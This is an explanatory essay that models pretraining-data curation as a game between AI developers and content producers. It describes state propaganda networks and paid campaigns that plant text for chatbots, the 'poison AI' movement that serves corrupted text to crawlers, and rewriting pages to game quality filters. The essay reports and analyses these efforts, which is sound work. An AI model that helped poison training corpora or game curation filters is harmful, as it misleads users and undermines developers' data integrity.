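# Pretraining corpora as a strategic game between AI developers and content producers

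## How web text becomes training data, and why its authors may care

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from a large body of text. Most of that text comes from the open web. Developers, the organisations that train the models, collect it, discard most of it and decide how much weight to give the rest. The producers of the text are people, firms, governments and automated sites, and most of them were not writing for models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that many do not know a model has learned from their writing. But some do know, and they write, or refuse to publish, with future models in mind. The developer's best choice then depends on what producers are likely to publish, and the producers' best choice depends on what the developer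 is likely to keep. Game theory studies choices that depend on each other in this way.

### From page to model

Suppose a small firm that makes bicycle pumps publishes a page on how to choose one. A crawler, which is a program that follows links and saves copies of pages, first has to find it. Many developers start from the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that releases a new crawl roughly every month. Its November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages, a skewed sample of the web that is heavy on English, wikis, news sites and blogs. A site's position in the web's network of links sets its priority in the crawl. Common Crawl (2026) publishes a measure of this position, called harmonic centrality, along with an index in which the pump maker can look up which of its pages the crawler has captured. Marketers already use both. *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026), a guide that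 Common Crawl published for marketers, says, "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." This is a little overstated, since some developers run their own crawlers.

The firm can also refuse AI crawlers in robots.txt, a file that states what crawlers may fetch from a site. About 13% of 668,523 sampled sites had rules for AI crawlers in September 2026, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

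The later steps are easiest to follow in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model, because its developers published the procedure with numbers. They took 104 Common Crawl archives ending in December 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents, and extracted the plain text from the web code. They then applied rules that take little compute to remove addresses on a blocklist, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, common spam phrases and anything not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists typical thresholds, such as a length of 50 to 100,000 words and a mean word length of 3 to 10 characters. A readable guide to pumps would pass, but a page that is mostly a specification table might not, since one widely used corpus, FineWeb, requires punctuation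 on more than 12% of lines.

Next the developers removed duplicates. Exact copies made up 67% of what was left, and near-copies made up 23% of the rest. After a final pass that cut long repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents remained, under 4% of the original number. Deduplication reduces forty captures of an unchanged page to one, which weakens part of the marketers' theory. Common Crawl suggests that sites with high centrality gain weight in training because the crawler visits them more often and they appear in more archives. After deduplication, a well-linked site still has the advantage that the crawler reaches more of its distinct pages.

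Developers do not all apply their filters in the same order. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline that first removed exact duplicates, cutting 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then applied its blocklist, which left 39.1 billion. So a producer cannot use the percentages from one pipeline to estimate the chances that its text will remain in another.

The surviving pages then get a quality score. The Olmo developers trained a small classifier to tell instruction data, explanations and chat transcripts from ordinary web text, so a page scores well if it resembles a helpful answer. They sorted every page into one of 24 topics and, within each topic, one of 20 quality tiers. Other developers define quality differently. FineWeb-Edu, another public corpus, scores pages on educational value, while *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) adapted two existing language models as judges and kept only the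 text these rated as high quality. Each definition favours some authors over others. Ziems and colleagues report that filters trained on Wikipedia and a similar collection favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. The authors who lose out did not know their pages would be scored.

Last comes weighting. If page *i* has *nᵢ* tokens and the developer repeats it *rᵢ* times, its share of the pretraining corpus is

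*sᵢ* = *rᵢnᵢ* / Σⱼ *rⱼnⱼ*,

and the whole procedure so far amounts to choosing the *r*'s, with zero for every discarded page. To set them, the Olmo developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics, estimated how performance varied with the mixture, and picked the one with the lowest predicted error. This raised science, mathematics and software far above their natural share. Within a topic, quality decided the rest. In one example they give, the bottom 40% of pages disappear and the top 5% appear seven times. The pump maker therefore has reason to care about the topic under which its page falls as well as about its score. The final mix had 5.93 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages. A page of 1,000 tokens in the top band would make up about one billionth of it, though a much larger part of what the corpus contains about pumps.

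The model then trains on this mix, and afterwards, more briefly, on selected material. In post-training, developers use sample answers, preference judgements and reinforcement learning to turn the model into an assistant. Web authors have almost no way to contribute to post-training, because single organisations usually assemble the instruction data and preference judgements often come from very small groups. Ziems and colleagues mention one Chinese dataset that relied on 28 annotators.

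The pump maker can observe much of this process for Olmo 3, because its developers released the training mix and the classifiers, so anyone can look up a page or score it. With a closed model, the firm sees only crawler visits in its server logs and, much later, the finished model's answers. The gap between the latest crawl and the model's release was about six months for *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (October 2025 to April 2026) and close to a year for Olmo 3.

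### The training channel and the retrieval channel

Web text can also influence an assistant's answers without being used in training. Many assistants look up web pages when a user asks a question and draw on what they find. Much of the public evidence about "influencing AI" concerns only this retrieval channel, not the training channel just described.

The best-known example comes from Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist who published an article on his personal website ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, based on a contest he had made up. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The systems had looked the article up, since a page cannot go through crawling, filtering and months of training in a day, although a blog post about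 the case is titled *Poisoning AI Training Data*. If Germain had deleted the article, the effect would probably have faded as search indexes updated, whereas text that has shaped a model's parameters keeps influencing that model after the page is gone.

OpenAI runs one crawler for training (GPTBot), another for search (OAI-SearchBot) and a third agent that fetches pages when a user's request requires it. Site owners can treat these channels separately, for example by allowing the search crawler and blocking the training one. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so the same copy of a page can end up in either channel. A useful test of a claim of influence is to ask the model a question with its search tools switched off, then ask the same question of a model trained before the page existed.

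### Players, moves and aims

The players are a developer and many producers, though in reality several developers draw on much the same public text. A producer can write something new, rewrite a page so that it scores better, flood a subject with documents, withhold text by blocking crawlers, or poison the corpus with text meant to make a model behave in a way its developer does not want. The developer chooses the curation rule, which determines which documents enter the corpus and how much each counts.

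Each side has information the other lacks. The developer sees the text, its address, its crawl date and all its copies, but not the author's purpose, and it may not be able to tell that forty sites under forty names belong to one owner. A producer knows its own purpose and costs but seldom knows the developer's rule for selecting text. Most producers, as noted, are not players in the game, and their text can be treated as fixed. On a subject that few of them write about, one determined producer can supply a large part of the available text.

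Developers want a capable model for a given amount of training. The Olmo developers chose their topic weights by average performance on a set of test tasks, and an objective like that barely registers whether the corpus is fair to rival makers of bicycle pumps. Producers want various things:

- **To inform.** A health agency wants models to give the right dose of a medicine. Its interests and the developer's nearly coincide.
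- **To persuade.** Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, about 150 sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned that the network seemed to aim at chatbots more than at human readers. Chatbots did repeat its claims, but an answer alone does not reveal which channel carried them.
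- **To sell.** The pump maker belongs here, as do the marketers who track their rank in Common Crawl. Some curation rules target their habits directly: for academic PDFs, the Olmo developers dropped any document in which spam or search-optimisation keywords exceeded 0.4% of the words.
- **To degrade the model.** A novelist who objects to the use of her books may want the model to get worse. Here the two sides' interests are plainly opposed.

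A developer cannot infer a content producer's aim from what the producer does. A health agency and a propaganda network may both publish hundreds of similar pages, and a rule against doing so affects both equally.

### Best responses, and who moves first

An invented example illustrates the basic concepts. The pump maker has one rival. Each firm can publish one page at no cost, or four differently worded pages at a cost of 2. Influence over what future models output about pumps is worth 10 in total, and the two firms split it in proportion to their pages in the corpus. Real influence need not be proportional to page count. The pump maker's payoff comes first in each cell.

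| | Rival publishes one page | Rival publishes four pages |
|---|---|---|
| **Pump maker publishes one page** | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| **Pump maker publishes four pages** | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

A player's best response is the action that serves it best given what the others do. For the pump maker, that is publishing four pages, whether the rival publishes one (a payoff of 6 rather than 5) or four (3 rather than 2). The rival faces the same payoffs, so both flood and each gets 3. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which every player is making a best response, but both firms would prefer that neither flooded, because each would then get 5.

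Now suppose the developer is also a player. It can run a check that traces who owns the pages and counts each owner's pages as one. Running the check lowers the developer's payoff by 1, while unchecked flooding lowers it by 4. Under the check, a producer who floods gets half the influence and still bears the expense of the extra pages, so its payoff is 3, compared with 5 for publishing a single page.

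The outcome depends on who moves first. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the others respond. If the developer leads and announces the check, no firm floods the corpus, and the developer pays 1. If the producers lead, the developer sees the corpus before deciding whether to check it. It would check a flooded corpus, since the check costs 1 and skipping it would cost 4, but it would not check a clean one. Firms that foresee this publish one page each, and the developer pays nothing. The developer therefore does better here by moving second, provided that it can notice flooding before it pays for the check and that the firms anticipate its response. Firms that don't anticipate it will flood the corpus anyway and waste their money.

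If neither side sees the other's choice, as when the developer fixes a secret rule before anyone has looked at the text, no fixed set of choices is stable. When the developer always checks, neither firm floods and checking is wasted, but when it never checks, both flood. In equilibrium, the players therefore randomise. With these numbers, the developer checks one time in three, and at least one firm floods one time in four.

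Actual corpora mix these cases. When a developer collects old crawls and then chooses a filter, the producers have moved first and can no longer respond. This describes most of the text in Olmo 3. But its filtering closely follows DCLM, a recipe other researchers published in 2024, and its crawls run to the end of that year, so producers of the latest pages could in principle have known about a similar filter. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports a model whose developers did no quality filtering of their own and relied on the ready-made DCLM and FineWeb-Edu collections. The text in those collections is fixed, but the classifiers used to filter it are public, so a developer who runs them over next month's crawl moves first, intentionally or not.

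*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order of play depends on how often each side adapts. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write whatever gets past it, and the filter's owner leads. If the owner retrains it every couple of hours and spammers adapt once a week, the spammers have to anticipate the retrained filter, so they lead. The same reasoning applies to corpora, though the proofs concern a decision rule facing people who learn gradually, not language models. A developer can refilter an archive as often as it likes, while a producer can change only future captures, so the developer follows unless it reuses one public filter for years.

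Three existing bodies of theory each cover part of this game, though none began with pretraining corpora. Strategic classification studies people who change what a decision rule measures to get a better result, as loan applicants do with credit scores. It fits the case of a publisher who adjusts a page to get past a quality filter. Performative prediction covers the longer loop, in which a deployed model changes the data available to its successors. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) represents this as a map from a model's parameters θ to the distribution of data 𝒟(θ) that appears after deployment. Work on data markets examines whether the text gets written at all, and on what terms. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), creators choose between writing by hand, using generative AI and leaving the platform, and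 payment can change that choice. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) is closer in subject and models publishers who compete for citations in question-answering systems. Because these systems use retrieval, a publisher can see today's answer and revise the page tomorrow. Results that depend on such quick feedback may not hold for a corpus that takes a year to become a model.

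## What producers do to reach future models

### Authors who write for models

Some authors try to influence future models by publishing useful writing where crawlers can copy it. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *You Should Write More Online* that much of the value of writing today lies in getting it into language models. In his view, people who stop publishing erase their facts, values and preferences from later models. He also uploads documented code to GitHub so that models get better at the kind of work he asks of them. "I would, in fact, pay money to ensure Gwern.net is in training corpuses," he writes. He suspects that early text may matter most, since models will help generate their successors' training data.

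The economist Tyler Cowen passed this argument on to his readers in the Marginal Revolution post *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024). His own reason has more to do with being remembered. Human readers forget nearly every author, but someone's great-grandchildren could still learn from a model what that person thought. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, expects that authors will eventually pay AI companies to train on their books, because hardly anyone will hear of work that the models weren't trained on.

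In *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, Gwern recommends publishing plain pages without login walls, on subjects that few others cover, such as personal experience, unusual preferences and approaches that failed. He advises against politics and current news, which models will be trained on too much of already, and against long quotations, which might lead a deduplication filter to discard the whole essay. He also warns against trying to trick a model, for example with science fiction posing as a factual record of how an AI behaved. He thinks models can already detect this and will get better at it. He labels all of this speculation, and his evidence that his own writing has had an effect is anecdotal. He reports that models can imitate his style and recognise comments he posted anonymously, and that they sometimes adopt a mentor character called "Gwern". Another writer, Janus, traces that character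 to Gwern's early essays on GPT-3, written when few others were asking what it might be like to be a language model.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that opinions can spread this way. In *Writing For The AIs* he considers a good essay in favour of atheism. He argues that developers will train the assistant to be neutral on religion after pretraining, and that the other traits they instil will also shape its religious opinions. Even without this training, one essay would barely move a model that took a weighted average of everything in its corpus about religion, which spans thousands of years of writing. Only someone who published in bulk (he mentions a strategy of 5,000 related novels) could shift it. If the model instead thought the question through for itself, a superintelligent one would get far beyond anything the essay could add. Writing for models has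 to work somewhere between these cases, and Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would allow that.

The averaging argument is strong for subjects like religion and weak for subjects like bicycle pumps, where there is little other text to dilute one producer's work. Alexander partly accepts this for facts. GPT sometimes refers him to his own old posts, and he considers this worthwhile, though only until models can review the evidence as well as he can. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who wants to get his writing into the training data early, takes about the same view. He hopes models will pass his ideas on to other readers, but thinks it pointless to try to shape their personalities. Alexander's argument is awkward for contested subjects, because if influence depends on a producer's share of the text, a lone essayist should give up while a government that can afford thousands of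 pages has a reason to continue.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network of pro-Kremlin sites has published millions of articles with the help of AI tools. The best evidence about whether they reach training corpora is in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council. The group counted the pages from the network's English-language site that Common Crawl had archived, and found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if a single monthly crawl contained all 40,000, they would make up only about 0.002% of it. Their share of the pages on a narrow subject that matters to Russian foreign policy could be much larger.

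DFRLab also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with no post-training, had memorised propaganda. It gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model produced the rest. This could not work for the Pravda network, which published most of its text after the model's training data ends in December 2023, so DFRLab used older material. The model reproduced one article almost word for word, a January 2023 piece by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. It had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a Russian operation called Doppelgänger, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them.

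Glassbridge, a Chinese network, failed because many of its pages load their text with JavaScript. Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript, so it archived those pages without their text. Press releases on the same domains were in plain HTML, and the model could reproduce one of them, about a Chinese state documentary on the Iraq War, nearly verbatim.

DFRLab concludes that "LLM training data has already been compromised." This is right for Common Crawl, and a few propaganda texts clearly did get into one older model. But a model that can complete an article from its first sentence may still give a sound answer to a question about laboratories in Ukraine, and DFRLab did not test how the model answers such questions. It is also unclear why text from RT got into the model and text from Reliable Russian News did not. DFRLab points to the heavy archiving of the RT article. Other sites may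 also have copied the article, or Meta's filters may have removed the Doppelgänger site, but outsiders can't check either possibility.

Chatbots repeat the network's claims, but the reason is disputed. The American Sunlight Project calls the network's activity "LLM grooming", which suggests that planted training text is to blame. The rival explanation is a data void, a subject on which so little reliable text exists that a chatbot searching for an answer finds mostly propaganda. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes propagandists exploiting such gaps. If planted training text is the cause, it should still affect answers with search switched off, whereas false claims caused by a data void should appear where good sources are scarce and fade once someone publishes a good article.

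Most public tests examine chatbots that can search, so they don't separate what a model learned in training from what it retrieved. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims on topics in the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. News topics are usually more recent than a model's training text, so these claims more likely came from retrieval than from training.

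Chatbots did better in a later test by NPR and NewsGuard. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they failed less often than search engines. The standards differed somewhat, since a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page contained false information and nothing else. NPR also found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. This fits the data-void explanation, because it suggests that chatbots mostly pass on what search returns. Training could also have an effect, and DFRLab expects that Pravda text may only now be entering the training data of newer open models.

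### Governments that pay for text

Israel's purpose is documented in a contract, whereas outsiders have to infer the Pravda network's. In September 2025 the Israeli government hired Brad Parscale, who had managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). His firm, Clock Tower X, filed the disclosure that American law requires from agents of foreign governments. The filing lists websites and content meant "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Under the contract, Israel also pays for monthly search-engine campaigns and judges the firm by the "sentiment movement" it achieves, according to Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*. Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that he was trying to influence ChatGPT and Claude.

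Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the contract is worth $46.5 million and has produced hundreds of blog posts since October 2025. Most of the sites get only a few hundred visitors a month. When Drop Site News asked Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, it answered "Yes" and cited one of Parscale's sites as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited his sites. Each site carries a notice that Clock Tower X distributes the material for the State of Israel. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned this in answers about one of the sites, but Perplexity and Copilot did not.

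The cited answers are evidence of retrieval, not training. Drop Site News described the sites' pages as "a drop in the bucket" of Common Crawl. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) later said the investigation had found that Copilot and Gemini "had been successfully trained" on the sites. Together, the citations and the pages in Common Crawl do not establish that either model was trained on them. Parscale's team told Axios that they were "seeing success" but declined to provide data.

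The second Israeli project looks like an American think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. Politico first reported on it in August 2026 after finding a foreign-agent filing, and the other coverage follows from that investigation. The American advertising firm Piro runs the institute's website for the Israeli Government Advertising Agency, which pays through the French group Havas. Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* notes that Havas had also contracted Clock Tower X. The filings include invoices for $900,000 in April 2026 and another $100,000 in June, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. Piro also has to file the institute's publications, so anyone can read the Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) with a Department of Justice stamp dated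 7 August.

The site published 124 reports in nine days, totaling over 560,000 words, or about 4,500 per report, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of them through an AI detector, which flagged 11 as machine-written with high confidence and the other with moderate confidence. The titles are questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as "What is the Current Situation in the Gaza Strip?", and the reports have footnotes, statistics and a neutral tone. A few contradict the Israeli government. One calls foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, although the prime minister has promoted that theory.

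All this resembles what public relations advisers now recommend. They suggest clear structure and many headings, according to an American Scholar article quoted in Slashdot's *What Happens When Humans Start Writing for AI?*, which sums up the advice as "you must write more like ChatGPT." Still, Piro's agreement does not mention chatbots. The case that the reports were written for chatbots rests on their form, on a file that makes the site easier for language models to read, and on Piro's marketing of a service called "AI Story Optimization". The firm's co-founder told Politico that its work was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record.

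Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing the site. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, points out that citing a site is different from retraining a model on it. *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) asserts that such text also enters the training data, where its sources are lost. That may happen eventually, but the site began publishing in August 2026, and months pass between a crawl and a model's release, so few current models could show an effect.

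### Local news sites and voter guides

Ahead of the American midterm elections of November 2026, several news organisations tested what chatbots cite. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard examined 168 answers from seven chatbots and found that 48.2% cited at least one partisan site posing as independent local news. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The analysts asked about candidates and issues that the partisan sites had already covered, according to the extract in SEJ's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026), so the figure does not apply to election questions in general.

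A month later Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported NPR's investigation of ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a close race for the House of Representatives. One, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in that candidate's district cared about affordability, it listed him first and linked to the Beacon. In NPR's test, 19 responses, about half, cited the network. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, according to Huo, so whether this strategy works depends heavily on how a company selects its sources.

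The security firm VisionHeight places the ten sites in a group of 37. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) adds that each of the ten candidates has a second site, which publishes only opinion articles urging people to vote for that candidate. NPR could not find out who runs any of the sites. If one operator runs them all, they are false identities in the sense used here, many apparently separate sources with one producer behind them.

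Ben Torres Ezrick, a former technology executive, used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates for the Ballot Brief, which he openly meant for chatbots as well as people. In *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, Duncan and Schaul (2026) describe a test that The Washington Post first ran in September 2026. The newspaper asked chatbots from six companies for a voter guide covering every race on the ballot at an address in each of the country's 3,100 counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers and Copilot in 75%. Ezrick's own data showed that Microsoft's systems referenced the site more than 680,000 times in 30 days.

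The site mistakenly merged two candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and credited a senator with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office. Copilot repeated the claim about the senator. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, also worries about political slant, because Ezrick used to be an executive at Rumble, a video platform popular with the right. However, the errors the Post lists look like the result of carelessness rather than slant.

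The site succeeded partly because Ballotpedia, an established reference work with a staff of about 90, had been blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings. After the Post showed OpenAI its results, ChatGPT's rate fell to 4% within about a week, much too fast for OpenAI to have pretrained a new model. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit guides, but in the second round of tests it began linking to the Ballot Brief frequently.

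### Attempts to make models worse

Some producers want to make future models too unreliable to use by feeding them misleading or corrupted material, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. One project, Poison Fountain, began in January 2026. Its anonymous founders, who describe themselves as AI industry insiders, ask website owners to serve corrupted text to AI crawlers. The Reddit forum r/poison started the same month and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

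The forum has one documented success. Its members posted absurd stories claiming that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 (in one, the vice president had bitten him), and for a time DuckDuckGo's AI summary reported his death to people who asked. DuckDuckGo seems to have corrected it since. Because the claim concerned a very recent event and the tool summarises search results, the error almost certainly came from retrieved pages rather than from training. The episode is therefore little evidence of whether the movement can achieve its actual aim of damaging models through their training. There is no public evidence that either project has made a trained model worse.

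Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the forum because the posts are clearly satire. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, sees little practical difference between the forum's methods and ordinary marketing to chatbots. He said "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign."

### Sorting the cases by channel

| Case | Aim of influencing models | Evidence of retrieval | Evidence of training |
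|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern | Stated openly | Not tested | Anecdotes about style and a "Gwern" character |
| Pravda network | Inferred | Chatbots repeat its claims, probably through search | About 40,000 pages in Common Crawl, no test of a model |
| RT article, Chinese press release | No sign of one | Not tested | Llama 3.1 reproduced both almost verbatim |
| Clock Tower X | Stated in the contract | Perplexity and Copilot cited its sites | A small number of pages in Common Crawl |
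| Hanover Institute | Inferred from Piro's marketing and the site's design | ChatGPT and Perplexity cited it | None, and too recent for most models |
| Partisan local-news sites | Inferred | About half of answers in two tests | None |
| Ballot Brief | Stated by its founder | 22% of ChatGPT's answers, 75% of Copilot's | None |
| r/poison | Stated openly | One false DuckDuckGo summary | None |

The strongest evidence that models were trained on a producer's text concerns material that RT and a Chinese broadcaster wrote for human readers in early 2023, before much of the effort to influence models began. Where producers clearly meant to influence models, the measured effects came through search rather than through training. Gwern's essays come closest to an exception, but nobody has compared a model trained on them with one trained without them.

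This may partly reflect what people can measure. Ezrick can count references to his site every day and change it the same evening, while Gwern has to wait for a new model and then guess which of its behaviors came from his writing. A producer who wants results before an election or a contract renewal will work on search first. The same pages may later enter a corpus as a by-product, if they pass the developer's filters.

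## Quality filters as a test that authors can prepare for

After crawling and deduplication, a page has to score well with a quality classifier, and its author can raise that score by rewriting the page. Computer scientists developed strategic classification to study this kind of behaviour in decisions about people. They proved none of its theorems for pretraining corpora, so the results apply only where filtering pages resembles judging applicants.

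### What the classifiers look for

The DCLM recipe, which the Olmo developers followed closely, relies on a very simple classifier. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half ordinary web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier scores a page by how closely its words and pairs of neighbouring words resemble those in the good examples. The recipe keeps the top 10% of pages.

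They chose these examples because models trained on the filtered text did best. On an average of 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, the model scored 41.0, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia. Human judgements of quality did little to help find useful training text. In a smaller test, keeping only the pages with the highest PageRank, a measure of how well linked a page is, gave worse results than using no such filter. Developers therefore have little reason to reward links at this stage.

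The FineWeb-Edu classifier predicts how a larger model would rate a page's educational value. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Llama 3 70B rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, and the developers trained a small model on those ratings. They kept pages with a score of 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. They prompted Llama to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. Compared with the unfiltered corpus, the filtered one has proportionally more text about education and history, and less about business, law, entertainment and travel.

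Neither classifier checks whether a page is true, and both can reject good writing. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a DCLM-style classifier that gave many informative, well-formed pages a zero probability of being high quality. Its low-quality examples were ordinary web text, so it may have learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) similarly finds that, among the high-quality examples, such filters give most weight to those least like the ordinary web. An author may therefore gain more from not sounding like a typical web page than from writing well in general.

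Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, measured how much style alone can change a page's score. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. With the usual cutoff of 3, roughly 5% to 7% of pages went from rejected to admitted, depending on which of three classifiers scored them. Part of the error comes from the large models whose ratings the classifiers are trained to copy. On 100 pages chosen from those whose scores had changed most, human raters gave scores 0.77 lower on average than Llama, one of those large models.

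### The strategic classification model

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that notices pupils with many books at home do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents will buy books that nobody reads. The paper treats this as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". In the case of quality filters, the Jury is the developer and the Contestant is the author.

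1. The developer publishes a classifier *f*, where *f*(*x*) is 1 if it admits a page with features *x* and 0 if it rejects it.
2. The author, who knows *f*, may change the page's features from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*).
3. The author's best response is the version *y* that maximises *v f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*), where *v* is the value of admission.
4. The developer's payoff is the probability that the decision on the final version is the right one for the original page.

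In this game the developer moves first, as when it runs a public classifier over next month's crawl. An author whose page already passes leaves it unchanged. Any other author looks for the passing version that would take the least effort to write, and rewrites the page only if that effort is less than *v*.

The best classifier is easy to describe when costs are separable, which means that they have the form

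*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}.

In the simplest case, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the same function. Each version of a page then has a single cost, and the cost of changing the page is the difference between the new version's cost and the old one's. For example, a family with 50 books that wants 100 buys 50 more. The author will aim for the lowest-cost version that passes, so the developer loses nothing by admitting every other version that costs at least as much. The developer therefore has to choose only a cutoff on *c*₂. Hardt and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a cutoff from labelled examples. It calculates how far each example's *c*₂ could be raised before the cost exceeded the value of admission, then picks the cutoff that would make the fewest mistakes. They prove that, with enough examples, its accuracy gets arbitrarily close to the best possible.

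For general cost functions, they prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, is also intractable in the worst case under a similar assumption. The cost of rewriting text is probably not separable, since it depends on what the author starts with and which tools are available. A developer can still find a filter that works tolerably well, but it shouldn't expect a general method for finding the best one.

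### A worked example

Suppose that every page has a true score between 0 and 1 and that the developer wants pages with a true score of at least 0.5. All the numbers here are invented. Admission is worth 1 to an author. Rewriting can raise the score that the filter measures, but not the true score, and each unit of increase takes effort equivalent to 4 on the same scale as the value of admission.

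An author will pay at most 1, which buys a rise of 1/4 = 0.25. If the developer sets the threshold at 0.5, every page with a true score of 0.25 or more gets in. If it sets the threshold at 0.75, a page of 0.5 can just reach it (assume that an author who would break even goes ahead) and a page of 0.49 cannot. The filter then admits exactly the pages that the developer wants. In general the right threshold is

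*t* = *q* + *v*/*k*,

where *q* is the lowest true score the developer wants, *v* is the value of admission and *k* is the cost per unit. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, prove a version of this for filters that add up several features. The threshold rises by the value of admission divided by the cost of the cheapest way to gain a point.

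This works because everyone faces the same cost. Suppose instead that spammers' cost is only 2 per unit, perhaps because they have automated the rewriting. They will then raise their scores by up to 0.5, so spam with a true score of 0.25 reaches 0.75 and passes. No threshold now separates the two groups. Keeping out all spam below 0.5 would require a threshold of 1, but honest authors will still raise their scores by at most 0.25, so that threshold would also exclude their pages with true scores between 0.5 and 0.75.

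The developer can only trade one kind of mistake for another, keeping spam or removing honest pages. If honest pages and spam are equally common at every score, raising the threshold from 0.75 towards 1 removes as many honest pages as spam pages, so the total number of mistakes stays the same. The developer makes the fewest mistakes with a threshold of 1 if spam is more common, and with 0.75 if it is less common.

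### When rewriting costs almost nothing

Language models lower the cost of rewriting for everyone. The table shows the developer's best possible result as this shared cost per unit falls.

| Cost per unit | Largest rise an author will pay for | Threshold | Lowest true score admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1 (top of the scale) | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | Any | 0 |

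As long as the cost is at least 2, the developer can compensate by raising the threshold. Below 2, the threshold would have to exceed the maximum score. At a cost of 1, even the worst page can reach the maximum, so the score carries no information about the original page.

Actual filters are some way from this limit. In Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment, rewriting rejected pages in the style of Wikipedia cost little per page but got only a small minority of them past the filter. However, the rewriting model was not told to aim for a high score, and an author who did aim for one could presumably do better.

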